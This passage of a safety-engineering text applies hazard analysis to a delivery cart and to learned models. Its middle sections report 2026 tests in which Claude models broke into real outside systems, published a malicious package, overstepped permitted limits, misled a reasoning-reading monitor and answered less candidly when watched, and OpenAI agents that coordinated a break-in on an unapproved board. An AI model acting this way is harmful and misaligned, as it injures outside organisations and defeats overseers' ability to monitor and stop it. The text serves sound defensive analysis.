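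The evidence for large savings is weaker. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists at Idaho National Laboratory expect a model to halve the effort of writing nuclear safety documents. Nobody measured the saving over a whole document. The specialists had reviewed only one chapter, which gives a general description of the plant and its safety case. The hazard analysis is in other chapters.

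Critics worry that a model's draft will contain bad entries. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which concerns medical devices, lists duplicate hazards, generic failures and missing causal chains among the likely faults. Rules and automatic checks can remove some of these. Siddique's deeper objection applies even when every entry is correct. An engineer who starts from a model's draft tends to think in its categories and spend most of her time checking its entries. If she thinks of a danger that the draft omits, she may doubt herself. Her manager may also give her less time after seeing the draft appear in minutes. Reviewers of the story-writing tool *AHA!* had a similar worry.

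Siddique illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. Siddique assumes that reading the draft first, with less time, leaves her with only a tenth of her usual ability to find what the model missed. Together they find

65% + (35% × 0.1 × 85%) = 68%,

which is worse than the engineer alone. If she writes her own list first and then consults the model, Siddique's figure is 90%.

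Siddique makes clear that these percentages are assumptions, and the one-tenth figure is harsh. By the same arithmetic, reading the draft first would do no harm if the engineer kept at least about two-thirds of her usual ability. If the model found 80% of the hazards by itself, she would need to keep only about 30%, so the objection weakens as models improve. If the model misses the same hazards as she does, consulting it afterwards would add less than the calculation suggests.

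No one has measured how much of their ability safety engineers keep when they use language models to draft the analysis. The closest evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. That makes the danger credible, but the consultants were not looking for hazards, and the experiment dates from 2023.

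### Writing the human list first

Until someone measures the effect, the cart's team can avoid most of the risk by changing the order of work.

1. Before anyone opens the tool, each engineer writes a list of hazards and unsafe actions alone. The team combines the lists and saves a dated copy. The project schedule protects the hours for this.
2. Someone who knows the cart well checks the description that will go into the tool. If it doesn't mention that both sensors face forward, the model has little chance of finding the blind spot underneath.
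3. The model works from the description without seeing the team's list, so that the list can't steer it. Afterwards the team can show it the list and ask what is missing.
4. Two people go through the model's entries in small batches and record a decision and a reason for each. Thomas warns that a reviewer who receives a flood of results will fall back on looking for obvious mistakes.
5. The team keeps its own entries whether or not the model produced them, and does its own ratings.

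The record might look like this.

| Model's entry | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't brake while a person is in the path | Already listed | Same as U-1 |
| The operator unlocks the lid of the wrong cart | Add | Each operator watches several carts |
| The software brakes late because the driver ignored a warning | Reject | The cart has no driver |
| The brakes weaken after many stops on a steep hill | Test | Nobody on the team knows |

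The third entry is typical filler, because it would make sense for a car. The fourth shows why the team needs a category between accepted and rejected. The reasons also help later, when the design changes and someone has to decide whether a rejected entry has become possible.

The company could also measure how much reading a model's table first keeps engineers from noticing missing hazards, an effect that Siddique could only assume. It would remove ten known hazards from the table and give the table to engineers who haven't worked on the cart. A second group would get only the description of the cart. If the first group found four of the ten and the second found eight, reading the table first would have halved the number of missing hazards the engineers noticed. With ten hazards and a few engineers, the result would be rough, but the company would learn something about its own staff and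 tool.

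## Analysing products and agents steered by learned models

When a language model only drafts a hazard table, an engineer can check its work before anyone gets hurt. Other learned models issue commands directly. Some drive vehicles, and others work as agents that carry out long computer tasks by running commands and reading the results. Engineers can still draw a control loop for such a product, but they know much less about the controller inside it.

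### What changes when the controller is learned

Suppose the cart company replaces its hand-written driving program with a model trained on recordings of human drivers. The table of unsafe commands stays the same, because failing to brake for a person is equally dangerous whatever the reason, but the reason becomes harder to find. An engineer could discover the half-second leaf filter by reading the old program. The new model may filter its input in a similar way, but no line of code describes it. Testers would have to move a dummy into the path at many distances and see where the cart starts to hit it.

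The model's beliefs are also hard to determine. In the old program, a variable recorded whether the path was clear. A language model writes out some of its reasoning, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that this text can leave out factors that affected a decision. Its researchers also question models directly, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded. They have tools that translate a model's internal activity into sentences, but those sentences sometimes include fabricated claims.

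Behaviour can shift with each new version. In 2026 Anthropic put eight Claude models through the same simulated hacking exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted limits. Sonnet 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 12% of runs, and Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Newer versions were not always safer. Opus 4.8 caused severe harm in 39% of runs, compared with 22% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. If the cart passes 59 braking tests in a row, that is evidence only about the version tested, so the company would have to repeat the tests after every retraining.

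A learned controller may also treat a test differently from real use. The cart's old program braked for any object, so it couldn't behave better for a dummy than for a child, but a learned model could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This makes good test results hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. Some of the 2026 incidents described below happened because models mistook real settings for tests.

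### Three meanings of "loss of control"

In safety engineering, a product is out of control whenever nothing acts in time to keep it within safe limits, even if this lasts only two seconds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI and compares it with other definitions.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this among four risks that companies following the code must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

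Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required "no clear path to regaining control", wording that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses. The Singapore document includes cases where people gradually hand over control, as well as cases where an AI system undermines it.

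| Event | Safety engineering | EU code | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud blinds the cart for two seconds as it drives towards someone | Yes | No, because the cart is not a general-purpose model | No |
| A model under test breaks into outside computers for hours and nobody notices | Yes | Arguable, because people could shut it down but were not reliably directing it | No, because the testers could end the run |
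| A model copies itself to computers that nobody can find | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition to limit emergency plans to catastrophic cases. This is sensible for emergency planners, who don't need reports of muddy sensors. Designers need the broad definition because they want to catch problems while they are still easy to correct. A company that used only the narrow definition could truthfully report no loss of control in a year when its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

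### Prompts for each part of the loop

An analyst who knows STPA may not know what tends to go wrong with a learned model. Barrett and colleagues wrote a table of prompts for the method's last step, the search for causes. They assume that a person is the controller and the AI is part of what the person controls. The table below gives some of their prompts, each with a question it might raise about a cart with learned driving software.

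| Part of the loop | What might go wrong | Question for the cart's team |
|---|---|---|
| The person's rule for acting | People depend on the product too much to stop it, or relax the limits after a lucky year | Would the company withdraw its carts in the week before Christmas? |
| The person's beliefs about the AI | The training rewarded something slightly different from what people wanted | Did the model learn to avoid people, or only to avoid complaints? |
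| The AI itself | It has its own priorities and follows only the commands that suit them | Does the cart obey a stop command when it is running late? |
| Commands and feedback | The AI treats a genuine controller as an impostor | Could the cart reject a real operator's stop command? |

In one of their scenarios, which is less obviously bad, the AI ignores a command because obeying it would be dangerous. The cart's designers want something similar when the signal drops on a tram track, where the cart should finish crossing before it stops. But they chose that exception and can test it. If a learned model develops its own exceptions, the operator no longer knows what the stop button will do.

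Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an invented intelligence-agency system that scans online conversations for bomb threats, and found them easy to use. This is weak evidence, because they had written the prompts themselves and did not compare the results with those of a team working without them. They do not claim that their framework is the best possible or that it will find every hazard. It covers only systems already in operation, with a human controller, and they leave open whether it would work for AI far more capable than people. It also leaves out agents that interact with one another, which is a serious gap because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that used an unapproved message board to coordinate a break-in lasting several days.

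### Coding agents inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse the organisation around the model. Their example is a generic AI developer whose coding agents change the company's own software. They built this example from laws and from documents published by real developers, then applied three methods to it.

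Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way to search a written plan for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. It produced about 50 findings. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but name nobody to carry out four important actions:

- keeping the access rules up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks
- reporting incidents
- pausing or restricting a model

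One named role can widen a model's use inside the company before its audit is complete, but no named role can narrow it again.

The STPA control diagram has three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. One unsafe command is the safety team stopping an agent after it has produced something harmful. A slow approval procedure or a warning that sits in a queue could cause this delay. The cart has the same problem when old drive commands delay its brakes.

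The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to study how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to an accident. Using it produced four such patterns. Several safeguards may weaken at the same time because staff are under the same pressure to work faster. A new model may go into use overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. As agents write more of the code and tests, their mistakes can become the standard for judging later work. Finally, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside the code may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

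Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a role missing from the published documents may exist inside a real company. They did not rank the dangers because they had no operational data to show that any of the four patterns occurs. They also accept that other analysts might draw a different diagram, and that the language models they used to suggest scenarios may have skewed the list.

Their most useful finding is that no one is assigned the authority to narrow deployment, because a reader can check this against the documents and a company can respond by naming someone. They correctly add that tests of the model alone would not have revealed any of their findings. But a careful reader with no special method might also have noticed the missing role, and nobody has compared their method with that kind of reading. They are also inconsistent in their reasons for rejecting older methods. They set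 HAZOP aside partly because it isn't designed for an adversary, yet acknowledge that FRAM has the same limitation.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, considers a narrower danger, in which a coding agent plants hidden weaknesses that let sensitive information leak. Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommends using it alongside existing tests and emergency procedures. Mylius also expects a systematic method to let language models do more of the analysis.

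Rismani and colleagues have applied safety-engineering methods to text-to-image systems, which make pictures from written descriptions. STPA's definition of a loss covers more than physical injury, so it can include a degrading picture of a real person.

### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that should have been isolated. Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, which added a fourth incident.

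Each test was a hacking exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. A partner firm, Irregular, built the test environments. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, there was. Four models reached real systems, in seven runs that each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours:

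- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abandon its task.

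There were two control loops. The model controlled the computers it could reach, and Anthropic and Irregular were supposed to control the model. The model gave an unsafe command when it acted on a system outside the exercise. Anthropic and Irregular's failure to order the run stopped while this was happening was also unsafe. Each loop lacked information or commands it needed.

| Controller | What it needed | What it had |
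|---|---|---|
| The model | A list of the systems it was allowed to attack | No list, and a false statement that it had no internet access |
| The model | A way to end a task that had become impossible | None |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Proof that the test environment was sealed | An assumption that nobody had checked thoroughly |
| Anthropic and Irregular | A warning when the model reached the internet | Records to read afterwards, but no live monitoring |

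Anthropic tried to contact the owners of the outside systems, and the two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

#### Why the models kept going

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since it was arguably reasonable for the models to think everything was simulated. It revised this view in September, after its researchers read the models' written reasoning more closely, replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity.

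Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When separate copies of the model examined each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion from only about 1% of them. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then it decided that the internet was probably simulated.

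The model's rule for acting was faulty as well as its belief, because a serious possibility of harming outsiders was not enough to make it stop. The researchers replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

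A reminder of the limits helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run is therefore weak protection.

Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. When the researchers added clues that it was not permitted, the model attacked much less often. A clear list of permitted systems might have been enough to stop this model from attacking.

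The research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped by itself. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a possible sign that newer models respond better. When researchers replayed that moment, however, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ = 43%.

Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely. Giving the model a command for ending an impossible task reliably helped. It used the command every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

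#### Why nobody stopped them

The companies had enough time to intervene. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, deciding on its plan by about the 70th and publishing the package around the 1,400th. Even if the run took only ten hours, at a steady pace about seven hours would have passed between the decision and publication. Carlucci and colleagues cite a monitoring system at OpenAI that takes 30 minutes to review an agent's work, which would be too slow for a cart but would have left hours to intervene here.

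A fast monitor doesn't help if it gets the wrong information. Anthropic later tried one of its monitors, itself a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the instructions, commands and results. The reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. An operator can be misled in the same way about a relief valve when the display shows the software's command instead of the valve's position.

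Hiding the reasoning from every monitor could also let harm go undetected. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had identified the harm in its reasoning. A company could run two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without, and investigate when either raises an alarm.

#### Which repair would have been enough

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. That is probably right, and sealing them is the most urgent repair. But sealing can't protect anyone when a task requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

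Some of the causes arose before the tests. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised tasks that were impossible to complete properly and was rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse in safety tests. Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. The safety tests could not have given a clear warning, because they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

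Most of this evidence comes from the company that made the models, and language models did much of the grading. The replays also used edited or imitated versions of the original environments, so their exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, wide access for its own investigation.

### When the controller works against its overseers

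Engineers developed hazard analysis mostly for parts that break and people who make honest mistakes. A learned model might instead hide its abilities, or behave well only while someone is watching. This would undermine any safeguard that depends on dangerous commands being spread at random. If a monitor checks 99 of every 100 commands, it will check about 99% of the dangerous commands that occur by accident. But if a model can identify which commands go unchecked, it can place all the dangerous ones among them, and the monitor will check none. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged that its coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards.

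Barrett and colleagues reply that STPA was always meant for organisations as well as machines, and that people deceive their supervisors too. A chief executive controls thousands of employees who together know far more than she does. They concede that AI may deceive faster and on a larger scale, and that controlling a superintelligent AI would be a different challenge. They argue that even if no workable control structure exists for some future system, the analysis could help its designers see that they should not build it.

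This reply is convincing for the table of unsafe commands, because the table is the same whether a command comes from a mistake or a plan. It is less convincing for the search for causes. An analyst can write "the model sends false feedback", but has to guess how, and a capable adversary would look for a way that the analyst missed. Barrett and colleagues also accept that no method is certain to find every hazard, so an analysis that found no problem would not show that a system was controllable.

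The 2026 incidents fall somewhere between an honest mistake and deliberate resistance. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, no coordination and no goal beyond the assigned task. Yet when researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, it admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers if told that operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. For whatever reason, it was less candid about itself when it expected operators to read its answers.

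Designers should therefore treat a learned model's account of its own behaviour as unconfirmed, and enforce the most important limits with something the model can't change. On the cart, a bumper switch wired directly to the motor would still work whatever the driving model had learned.

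## Reviewing the analysis after release

A hazard analysis describes the cart as it was when the team finished. Afterward, the company will send updates, open new routes and buy parts from new suppliers, so the analysis can become outdated without anyone noticing. The same can happen to a bumper switch, which cuts the cart's motor whatever the driving software does, but only while its contacts are clean. If they corrode, the fault goes unnoticed until someone presses the bumper.

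Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, traces accidents in service to assumptions that don't hold. Some assumptions were wrong from the start. Others fail because people don't run or maintain the product as its designers expected, or because the product or its surroundings change. She proposes writing the assumptions down and checking them while the product is in use.

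### Assumptions, indicators and owners

A leading indicator is a measurement that shows an assumption is weakening before anyone gets hurt. Leveson wants a record of the assumption behind each indicator, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it fails. She also makes one person responsible for collecting the data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI-controlled machines, adds a deadline for the response, because a warning is useless once it is too late to step in. Three entries for the cart might look like this.

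| Assumption | Check | When to act | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes start to act within 0.6 seconds of either sensor detecting a person | The software logs the delay at every stop and reports it daily | More than 1 stop in 100 takes over 0.55 seconds | The cart lowers its top speed at once, and engineers look for the cause within a week | Lead braking engineer |
| An operator answers within 10 seconds when a cart stops on a crossing | The server logs every answer, and a manager reviews them weekly | The slowest 5% take over 8 seconds | Each operator watches fewer carts from the next shift | Operations manager |
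| The lower sensor detects a small child in dark clothes from 3 metres away | Technicians test ten carts a month with a dummy, and the supplier reports every change to the sensor | The distance falls below 3.3 metres, or the supplier reports a change | Nobody fits sensors from the new batch until they pass the braking test with the short dummy | Purchasing engineer |

The triggers come slightly before the assumption fails, which leaves the team time to act. For the same reason, the team should keep the measurements from its release tests as well as the pass or fail results. Carts with delays of 0.45 and 0.59 seconds both pass, but the second has almost no margin left. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording these margins for the next review, but warns that the team can't tell from them how long a product will keep passing.

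The team can find its assumptions by going through the loss scenarios and writing down what has to stay true for each remedy to work. Two hundred scenarios will produce far too many assumptions to watch closely. Leveson would keep any assumption that could plausibly fail during the product's life and rank the indicators by the severity of the hazard. Most assumptions could plausibly fail, so the list will still be long, but the team has to choose what to measure rather than measure everything. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the space shuttle just before it lost *Columbia* in 2003, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident.

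There is a little evidence that starting from assumptions reveals new warning signs. When researchers applied an extension of STPA called EWaSAP to a drinking-water plant, they found 43 signs, only six of which the staff were already using. The plant adopted 14. This shows that the plant's operators found the signs useful, but not that monitoring them prevented harm.

The company should also review a change to a warning threshold as carefully as a change to the brakes. At Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the staff switched off the refrigeration that kept a poisonous chemical cool, then raised the setting of the high-temperature alarm to match. The alarm could no longer give an early warning of the kind of reaction that released poisonous gas in 1984. Similarly, if the cart's braking delay rises to 0.57 seconds, the easiest way to stop the warning is to raise the threshold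 to 0.6.

### Changes that reopen the analysis

Indicators help with unplanned changes. For changes the company can foresee, Leveson recommends deciding in advance which ones will trigger a review. She calls these "signposts".

| Event | Example | What the team looks at again |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Sharper images for the remote operator | Every requirement that depends on the same computer or network |
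| New place of use | A town with 5% slopes, where the cart needs about 1.9 metres to stop instead of 1.7 | Speed limits, crossings and the people on the route |
| Near miss | A toddler's father pulls her out of the cart's way | The scenario that should have covered it, or the whole list if none did |
| Change of supplier | Cheaper brake pads | The FMEA row for the pads, and the braking tests |
| Accident with another company's product | The Cruise car drags a woman | What the cart does after touching someone |

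The update in the first row shows why the review has to cover changes that seem harmless. Operators have complained about blurred pictures, so an engineer improves the video. She doesn't touch the braking code, so she could reasonably call the update cosmetic. The review might go as follows.

1. The engineer lists what the update uses. The new video takes up more of the on-board computer's time and more of the mobile network's capacity.
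2. A colleague looks up the analysis entries that depend on either of them. These include the 0.6-second braking delay and the unsafe command in which an operator takes over near pedestrians with images over a second old.
3. Testers repeat the braking test with the video running, on a cart that has been driving for eight hours. The delay is now 0.75 seconds. The cart travels 1.25 metres before the brakes act and 0.7 metres while braking, about 1.95 in all, so it hits the dummy 1.8 metres ahead.
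4. The team either gives braking priority over video on the computer or limits the cart to 5.4 km/h while the video is on, which brings the stopping distance back to 1.7 metres. It then repeats the test.
5. Ten carts run the new version for a week before the rest, and the server can restore the old version on all of them.

Every update should go through at least the first two steps, because people who think a change is harmless are the most likely to skip the review. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it reused a rating from the earlier design.

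### Shell Moerdijk

Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, had a written procedure for reviewing changes, and the plant's management gave it a green score in its 2013 review. On the night of 3 June 2014, a reactor there exploded after a series of changes that nobody had reviewed properly. The Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) published its findings in *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015).

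Workers had just replaced the catalyst, the pellets that speed up the reaction, in two reactors. To prepare for production, operators warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid that Shell considered safe in this process. The liquid reacted with the fresh catalyst and produced gas. An automatic safeguard had closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, so the pressure rose. In the last two minutes it rose too fast for anyone to control. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and two people working nearby suffered burns and bruises.

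Shell's confidence in ethylbenzene went back to a single test.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Shell heats ethylbenzene with the catalyst of the time to 130°C and finds no reaction |
| 1999–2000 | Shell compares three catalysts and chooses a new one, but runs the tests without ethylbenzene and ignores start-up conditions |
| 2010 | A reactor at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, overheats to more than 685°C while warming up with the new catalyst |
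| 2011 | The supplier changes how it makes the catalyst, and the content of chromium(VI), a reactive form of chromium, rises from 0.1–0.2% to as much as 5% |
| 2014 | Shell's risk check assumes that the altered catalyst behaves like the old one, and nobody tests it with ethylbenzene |

The supplier didn't point out the 2011 change, because the catalyst still met the specification agreed with Shell. The new figure was on the safety data sheet supplied with the pellets, but nobody at Moerdijk noticed it. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, lists this poor communication among the root causes. The cart company can protect itself by requiring its sensor supplier to report every change, even those within the specification.

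Staff had also shortened the work instructions over the years, and the version the operators used omitted both the heating limit of 30°C per hour and the nitrogen flow. The operators chose to heat the reactor at 50°C per hour, with about half the nitrogen the designers had calculated. The investigators found that the reactor had needed more than three times the designers' figure, so restoring the original instructions would not have been enough. One assumption had been wrong from the start, and another had become less accurate each time the catalyst changed.

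Leveson argues that an indicator that checked for changes in the catalyst could have controlled the risk. That is plausible, because a clerk comparing two data sheets could have spotted the chromium. But somebody would first have had to write down "ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst" as an assumption that might fail. In her *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, she notes that the plant's engineers and managers could not imagine such an explosion. In a study of dangerous reactions in 2010 and 2011, Shell's analysts used a data sheet warning that ethylbenzene reacts violently with strong oxidisers, but did not consider whether it could react with the catalyst. A fixed rule to repeat the 1977 test whenever the catalyst changed would not have required anyone to suspect a reaction.

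The Nanhai incident was the better warning. The operators there thought that ethylbenzene had caused the overheating, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not look into the operators' explanation. The incident happened a year before the supplier changed its process, so if the operators were right, the catalyst could already react dangerously before the change, and an indicator that only compared new batches with old ones would have missed it. According to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, one lesson that Shell safety engineer Marion den Hollander drew from the accident is that design teams must let outsiders help review their experiments.

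The number of large leaks, the plant's most important measure of process safety, had been falling for years. Leveson suggests that this encouraged complacency. A leak count can show whether pipes and seals are holding, but the change of catalyst would not have affected it. DutchNews' *Shell fined €2.5m over blast and leak at Moerdijk plant* (2019) reports that a court fined Shell €2.5 million in 2019 for the explosion and a later chemical leak.

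### What hours without injury can prove

Companies often offer a clean record as proof of safety. Suppose the carts drive for 10,000 hours and injure nobody. If the true rate were 3 injuries in 10,000 hours, the chance of such a record would be

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = about 5%.

If the true injury rate were higher than 3 in 10,000 per hour, the chance of seeing no injuries in 10,000 hours would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call that rate the 95% upper limit. For any long record without injuries, dividing three by the number of hours gives a good approximation of this limit.

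A fleet of 1,000 carts runs for a total of 10,000 hours a day. A first day without injuries is therefore compatible with a true rate of three injuries a day. To lower the upper limit on the injury rate to one per million hours, the fleet would need 3 million hours without an injury, which would take 300 days. Those hours would also have to resemble future ones. Driving in a dry summer provides little evidence about driving on wet leaves, and an update that changes how the carts drive arguably restarts the count.

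A cart with a serious known fault could easily pass. In the invented trial of the half-second leaf filter, someone stepped out at the dangerous distance about five times in 10,000 hours. If each person had a 90% chance of jumping clear, the chance that all five would escape is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the company would probably see no injuries. The company could find the problem in its logs if the software recorded every time a person came closer than the stopping distance, which is a good reason to count near misses.

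Injuries and failures can disprove a safety claim much faster than their absence can support one. According to Leveson, the Boeing 787 batteries were estimated to malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more malfunctions in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

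UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators and links them to the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold to check a claim in the safety case. The share of stops in which the brakes act too late is a safety performance indicator because it helps check the claim that the cart stops within 1.7 metres, whereas deliveries per day is an ordinary business measure.

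The standard distinguishes leading indicators, such as how often the software classifies an object with low confidence, from lagging ones, such as the collision rate. The team needs both for the cart. A rise in late braking, a leading indicator, gives the team time to act. If collisions rise while every leading indicator looks normal, the team has missed an assumption.

This works much like Leveson's method, except that the team starts from the claims in the safety case rather than from the hazard analysis. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) likewise describes the indicators as a way to check that the assumptions behind those claims still hold. If an indicator crosses its threshold, a claim may be false, and the company has to investigate even if nobody has been hurt.

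Good results are harder to use. *A Subjective Logic-based method* points out that a long run of them affects the safety argument only indirectly, through periodic reviews and expert judgement, and proposes a formula for updating confidence from the data. A formula would make the reasoning visible, but it would still take a great deal of data to justify confidence about rare events. A company could also be tempted to use rising confidence as a reason to relax its thresholds.

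### Two recalls in 2026

Recalls show how review after release works under regulatory oversight. In the summer of 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled all 105 of its driverless cars over one incident that hurt nobody. A few weeks earlier, Abiomed had warned hospitals about a software error in the bedside controller for its Impella heart pumps.

| | Zoox: smoke | Abiomed: controller restarts |
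|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | On 20 June a car drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke | By 27 April the company had linked the error to one death and two serious injuries |
| First warning to others | 25 June, to the regulator | 14 May, to hospitals |
| Public notice | Recall report dated 8 July | Regulator's alert on 21 May |
| Repair | New software on all cars by 15 July | Software still in development on 22 June, with instructions for hospitals in the meantime |

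NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the Zoox incident. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. The firefighters put out traffic cones only after a remote worker had guided it backwards. Zoox began investigating two days later, found no similar event in its records and decided on a recall on 7 July. An earlier version of the report, which NHTSA received the next day, shows that Zoox was already taking extra steps to keep its cars away from fires.

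Twenty-five days from incident to repair is quick, and the software had been in use for only eight weeks before the incident. But neither version of the report gives a cause, so other companies can't tell which assumption failed. The software may have relied on firefighters to mark the scene with cones. The cart's team should check whether any of its own rules depend on a stranger having put up a barrier.

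Zoox had seen one such event, but the regulator could compare several companies and see whether an event that looked rare to one was common across the industry. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, a week before the recall became public, the top US road-safety official had described driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews as a "clear pattern".

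Another company's accident can also point to a fault in one's own product. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers Zoox cars that could lose track of a person lying beside them and then drive off. Zoox filed it in May 2025, 19 months after a Cruise car dragged a woman in San Francisco. The danger was not identical, because Zoox's cars had a separate system to detect a collision and alert remote staff. Some faults also stay in service for months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) concerns cars that sometimes crossed lane lines near junctions for no good reason over nine months.

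FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction*, a notice from the US regulator of medical devices, describes the unusual conditions in which the Abiomed error could occur. The patient had to have had almost no pulse for more than 80 minutes, and the pressure in the heart then had to change suddenly. When the error occurred, the screen went black and the pump stopped. The pump could take up to 75 seconds to return to its previous level, leaving a patient whose own heart was barely beating without its support. Switching to a spare controller didn't help, because the error would recur on the spare. The regulator put the recall in its most serious class on 22 June.

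Other notices about the same controller describe a different problem, that some units had not received updates or repairs. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Abiomed Automated Impella Controller (AIC)* (2026) records Abiomed's February warning that an alarm for a blocked fluid line could come late on 62 controllers with older software. A second FDA record with the same title reports that a company review in April found 91 controllers without several hardware repairs. These controllers had been missed because Abiomed made the repairs only when a controller came in for servicing. *FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (2026) reports that a further review of servicing records found more controllers with missing updates, and that no serious injuries or deaths had been linked to them by 8 September.

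Abiomed's staff could find those controllers in the company's records without waiting for an injury. The cart company can do the same every day by comparing the software version on each cart with the version it should have. It also needs a list of carts that are waiting for physical repairs, which the server can't make.

Hardware can still cause the greater harm. *FDA issues early alert for heart pump controllers following 3 deaths*, published by ASHE, an association of hospital engineers, describes a faulty sensor component that Abiomed had linked to three deaths and 37 serious injuries by 17 August.

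### Legal duties after sale

UL 4600 is voluntary, but the law increasingly holds companies responsible for what their products do after sale. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which each member state must implement through its own laws, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation for a defect without proving that the company was careless. A company that still controls a product through updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

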